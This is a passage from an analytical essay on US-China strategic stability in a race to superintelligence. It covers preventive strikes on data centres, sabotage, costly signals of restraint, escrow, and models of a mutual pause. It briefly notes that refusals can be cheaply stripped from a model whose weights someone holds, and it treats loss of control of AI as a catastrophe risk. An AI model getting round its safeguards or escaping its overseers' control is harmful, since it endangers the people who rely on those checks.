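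Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. But keeping them ignorant is hardly safer, because officials who first took superintelligence seriously during a crisis would have to judge the evidence and the military options at the same time.

### How much time an attack would gain

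The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. An attack that set the leader back six months would more than erase a four-month lead but remove only a quarter of a two-year lead. The leader could also retaliate in kind. If it set the attacker back six months too, the gap would return to its original size, and both countries' AI industries would be damaged.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that attacks on data centres probably would not stop progress for long. As algorithms become more efficient, chips accumulate and engineers learn to spread training over many sites, developers will eventually be able to advance without large data centres. An attack would therefore delay a project most if it came early, when evidence of danger was weakest, and fewer targets might be worth hitting by the time the evidence was convincing.

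Chip factories are harder to replace. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so China could reduce American supplies without striking American soil. But chips already in data centres would keep working, so a blockade or attack would do more to slow a project years from success than one weeks away. It could also start the war over Taiwan that both countries have so far avoided.

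### What Beijing expects

If American superintelligence really would disempower China, Beijing would probably come to expect this. Delaney reasons that China's intelligence services are competent enough to keep its beliefs fairly close to the truth. Still, China might see American progress clearly and not expect to be subordinated.

He also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical that today's approach, large language models trained with ever more computing power, will lead to superintelligence. Beijing has less reason to attack while that scepticism lasts. If it proved wrong, Chinese leaders might change their minds suddenly and late, with few options left.

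Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. CNAS examines whether China is pursuing AGI or concentrating on spreading useful but less capable systems. A government focused on spreading such systems may expect to gain power from using AI throughout the economy, which takes years. Clark interprets Burdette and Demelash as arguing that preventive attack becomes less likely if AI spreads slowly, because states that are behind expect to have time to catch up.

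American statements could persuade Beijing that losing the AI race would be permanent. Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2024 urged democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the Chinese Communist Party is determined to avoid the same fate. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

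Chinese reactions to Stokes's report in September 2026 give a limited view of opinion there. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) objected that Stokes had turned a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. The words "extremely reckless" in its headline came from the American arms analyst William Hartung. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) reported the response of Peng Jiahao, a Shanghai AI researcher, under a headline that attributed talk of attacking Chinese data centres to American anxiety.

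Neither outlet treated American AGI as a threat to China's survival. That fits Delaney's account of Chinese scepticism, but it is weak evidence of the leadership's views, since leaders would have little reason to advertise such a fear. The version in 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said this one had poisoned the atmosphere. Chinese military planners may have concluded that they should prepare to protect their data centres, or to retaliate if they lost them.

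### Predictions of sabotage and predictions of war

Some of these experts appear to contradict each other because they are forecasting different events.

| Source | More sabotage | Open attack or war |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Likely to be enough to stop a dangerous project | Physical attacks "likely unnecessary" |
| Root | Both states sabotage if the game is played once | The possibility makes the rivalry less stable |
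| Katzke and Futerman | Expected | A serious danger if superintelligence would be decisive |
| Rendall and colleagues | Possible, but might not work | Doubtful, though likelier if an intelligence explosion were evident |
| Burdette and Demelash | Not part of their main finding | Low probability, with attacks likelier from a state preserving a monopoly |

Root's model and Burdette and Demelash's judgement are compatible, because two states could ruin each other's training runs every month without coming close to war. MAIM's supporters would count some sabotage as a success if it persuaded the leading state to slow down.

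Delaney's estimates also imply a chance of about 17% that China would act and the United States would not back down. That outcome would not necessarily mean war, because the United States might only repair the damage or hack back. Someone could therefore accept all of Delaney's estimates and still agree with Burdette and Demelash that war is unlikely.

Experts disagree more sharply about what would happen if sabotage failed shortly before an expected breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder still includes missile strikes at that point. Mazarr thinks neither country could carry out enough of them without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues would expect the temptation to attack to be strongest then, if the breakthrough was plain to see. The probability of war could be low overall but much higher in that situation.

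## Measures to keep restraint when one side is ahead

A state winning an AI race has good reason to keep its rival calm, since a frightened rival may attack. It can try to convince the rival that losing would be survivable, or that attacking would achieve little.

Patell and Guest give the fullest account of how the leader, which they take to be the United States, could convince other governments that it would never trample them, even if AI made that easy. They call this policy "restraint", but it is deliberate and public, unlike tacit restraint.

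### Promises with a price

A leader gives up nothing by offering private assurances, so Patell and Guest look for signals that require a sacrifice. They sort these by when the leader makes the sacrifice and whether its later conduct affects how much it gives up.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
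| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | A large investment in making AI models obey such a rule |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Funding for that work every year |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips held in a country that could seize them |

In the model, the rival does not know whether the leader is aggressive or restrained. A restrained leader would gain nothing by using a decisive advantage against the rival. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it.

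Suppose each side would lose 5 in a war, and an aggressive leader would gain 8 from trampling its rival. A restrained leader would accept up to 5 in sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 13, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to trample. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so the rival can't use sunk costs to tell them apart. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

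Tying hands works if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 8. Both kinds of leader then keep the promise, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces. Reducible costs work the same way, but they don't require anyone to be outraged by a broken promise.

The leading state would face the penalty for breaking its promise only after AI had made it far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Foreign governments could punish the breach only in later dealings, which a dominant state might no longer need.

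The leader's intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In their model, the rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled. If those losses are 5 and 50, the rival will tolerate a 10% chance. If each four-year presidential term brings a 5% chance of such a change, the cumulative risk is just under 10% after two terms and about 23% after five. A promise that is good enough for an eight-year lead could therefore be far too weak if the lead is permanent.

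### Why doubt makes promises easier to believe

That calculation assumes the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage, the case in which Patell and Guest think commitment is hardest. A rival that doubts the leader will gain one needs less reassurance, sometimes much less.

Suppose a rival will tolerate a 10% overall risk that the leader gains a decisive advantage and uses it to trample the rival. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the leader would get it if so, it can tolerate a 40% chance that the leader would then trample it (50% × 50% × 40% = 10%). If the rival were certain that the leader would gain the advantage, it could tolerate only a 10% chance. Modest measures might lower the rival's estimate of that chance from 50% to 40%, but would be unlikely to lower it to 10%.

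Those doubts would fade as a breakthrough approached. If the rival came to think that each of the first two steps was 90% likely, it would tolerate only about a 12% chance of abuse. Assurances that had kept the peace for years could stop working even if the leader had broken none of them.

A rival would also tolerate more risk before attacking if it doubted that its attack would work. If an attack had only an even chance of preventing the advantage, and failure left the danger unchanged, the overall risk the rival would tolerate would double from 10% to 20%.

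### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that need no new technology. American developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Congress could demand more information about the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes. The defence secretary can limit reporting on some of these programmes to a handful of legislators.

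A stronger role for Congress in decisions about war would make a sudden attack harder, but the wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill that never passed would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might take an hour and involve no soldiers.

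Beijing would also judge such laws by how presidents behave. The Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. As Patell and Guest acknowledge, special rules for AI-derived weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling difficult or impossible, whatever a future president wanted. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that were unable to design a disarming weapon, or that refused to design one for anyone.

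Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply remove its refusals. Controls built into chips might block some capabilities, but their proponents said in 2025 that the technology could take several years. A rival would also have to be sure that no secret data centre was training an unrestricted model. Even a harmless scientific system might invent something with military uses. AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next, and passing it on could lock in a mistake.

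Patell and Guest go on to describe three more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept today.

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The arrangement would require secure remote computing and a way to disable the chips before American forces could recover them. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, since AI could make chips far more abundant. Patell and Guest even suggest pledging prized historical artefacts, whose supply AI would not increase. Chips abroad would also be at risk from unrelated wars, such as the one in which drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

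An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. It needs sensors and software that can't be fooled by its owner, who would have reason to fake an attack, or by its enemy, who would have reason to hide one. Shields would also have to make up most of the arsenal, or the rival would worry about the other weapons. A missile that shut itself down on entering the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location.

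Under automatic degradation, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, perhaps by cutting the power to military data centres. The mechanism would have to be one that the United States could not remove and its enemies could not trigger with false evidence. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered that process in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments being willing to enforce it.

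### Making an attack less useful

Michael Mazarr's proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* relies less on binding the leader. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium and presents it as an alternative to MAIM's threats of sabotage. It has four elements:

- formal commitments by both countries not to preempt each other's AI progress, with transparency and public assurances
- better intelligence on AI programmes and the risks they create
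- enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience against attacks and accidents, which he considers the most important

The commitment not to preempt fills a gap in Patell and Guest's approach, because a leader could promise never to trample its rival and still bomb the rival's unfinished AGI project to protect its own monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider such an attack by the leader the more likely kind of preventive war. Mazarr does not expect promises alone to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

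His resilience programme would disperse, conceal and harden AI infrastructure and prepare society to keep functioning while damaged. He wants each side to be certain that the other could retaliate, which he considers the true source of peace in the Cold War. That certainty reduces the gain from striking first. The third element is harder to make reassuring, since Washington could describe almost any acceleration as an effort not to fall behind.

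Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces a single decisive moment, but he accepts that a profound threshold could change leaders' calculations. His plan is therefore most convincing if progress is gradual and uneven, when the temptation to attack would be fairly weak anyway.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however the race goes, without trying to win it or slow it down. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

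Resilient data centres would make an attack less effective. In the earlier example, if an attack's chance of preventing the advantage fell from 50% to 20%, the rival would tolerate a 50% risk of being trampled, up from 20%. Countermeasures would instead reduce the power shift, because a new weapon gives less of an advantage if the other side can soon counter it.

Frelinger and Mueller address their advice to the United States, but the lagging state may need such a strategy more. If China were confident that its submarines would stay hidden and its government would keep functioning, it would have less reason to attack a leading American project. Washington would have to accept that Chinese defences could make Americans safer. The strategy would also work less well against AI that improved within weeks, because engineers need time to design and build countermeasures.

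### A pause in each state's own interest

A pause on superintelligence would slow the shift, but many strategists doubt that rivals would stick to it. Root found that rivals sabotage each other in his one-shot game, and RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) describes another model in which the race could become a prisoner's dilemma. Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), however, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

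The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* helps explain the disagreement. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both. The lagging state will keep a pause that the leader also keeps if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, so a safe loser gets 1 − W. s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which is 0.85. B is the boost from racing, and P is the leader's chance of winning if both pause. The leader's condition is the same, except that P becomes the lagging state's chance of winning.

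The table uses the paper's setting for moderate uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take, which makes B equal to 0.75. In the paper, losing is never worth less than zero, so the last row extends the paper's formula.

| Situation | C at which the leader keeps a joint pause | C at which the lagging state keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Even race, loser gets nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leader 80% likely to win, loser gets nothing | Any | 1.8 |
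| Same lead, losing is worth half a win | Any | 0.4 |
| Same lead, losing is as bad as winning is good | 0.4 | 4.6 |

A lagging government that feared subordination would keep the pause only if it considered a catastrophe 4.6 times as bad. If the leader could persuade it that losing would be tolerable, that threshold would fall to 0.4. Reassurance and a pause could therefore support each other.

A pause would also be easier to agree on before either side is sure how to build superintelligence. In the even race, halving the uncertainty about what it takes doubles the threshold to 1.6.

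However, a state that pauses in the model can still win, so the model describes a slower, safer race better than a lasting ban. Its states also choose only once, whereas real governments could abandon a pause when they thought they were close to winning. The paper cites the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks as evidence that governments increasingly fear catastrophe. But signing a declaration is much easier than giving up a lead, and Trump was still opposing global regulation in November 2026.

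### What rivals can leave unspoken

Few of these proposals address the possibility that a lead becomes permanent. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, does so by proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. It also proposes a verification plan and a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Under this plan, the leader would be bargaining over power itself, as in Chadefaux's model.

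| Measure | Link it weakens most | Could it work without an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Public vows, limits on war powers | Doubt about the leader's promise | Yes, though the effect is small |
| Escrow, automatic degradation | Doubt about the leader's promise | No, because somebody else must control or check the penalty |
| Active shields, limits on AI capabilities | Size of the usable advantage | No, because the rival must inspect them |
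| Dispersed and hardened data centres | Gain from striking first | Yes |
| Countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons | Size of the shift | Yes |
| Moratorium | Speed of the shift | Only if each side can see that the other has stopped |
| Letting rivals catch up | Permanence of the lead | Partly, since the leader can publish its research |

Rivals could keep an unspoken rule against firing missiles at data centres, but not one against training a model beyond a certain level, because they would disagree about the level and could not see who had crossed it. Controlling the speed, size or permanence of an AI lead will mostly require explicit limits and a way to check compliance.

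Espionage could help in the meantime. If Chinese spies could confirm that an American laboratory was not on the verge of superintelligence, their reports might calm Beijing. The leading side therefore has a reason to tolerate some spying, although the same spies might steal the model or identify targets. Inspectors pose similar risks, and Iran's experience suggests that accepting inspections does not guarantee safety from attack.

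The tools for verifying an agreement are also unfinished. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that a RAND strategy for keeping American options open includes building technology to verify possible agreements. The alert channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is an explicit arrangement, but it does not limit what either may build. If a breakthrough came before verification was ready, the two governments would have to rely on unspoken limits in a situation where such limits work poorly.

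### The advantage that reassurance gives up

Critics object that a leader who reassures its rival gives up a valuable advantage. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander favors a global pause, but if none is possible, he wants the companies that care most about safety to stay ahead. They could then spend their lead on safety research just before superintelligence, when AI could help most. A company that stopped alone would lose that time.

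Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this plan would work out much like an openly domineering one, since both call for the supposed good side to build dangerous AI first. A foreign government would have trouble telling them apart. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A lead that provoked an attack would not leave much time for safety research.

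Patell and Guest answer that their approach serves American interests, because even a war the United States was likely to win could be ruinous. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of to win a nuclear war. A promise not to trample does not require the United States to surrender its lead. But their stronger guarantees would require it to give up more than the promise implies, since a model that could not contribute to weapons might also be unable to help with much useful science.

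They also worry that a rival might exploit the leader's willingness to make commitments. If threatening an attack won Beijing one concession, it might threaten again and ask for chips, model weights or a share of the profits. By Schelling's reasoning, the leader would do better to offer something with an obvious stopping point, such as a promise not to overthrow the rival's government. A promise to share the benefits fairly would leave the two sides arguing over every percentage point.
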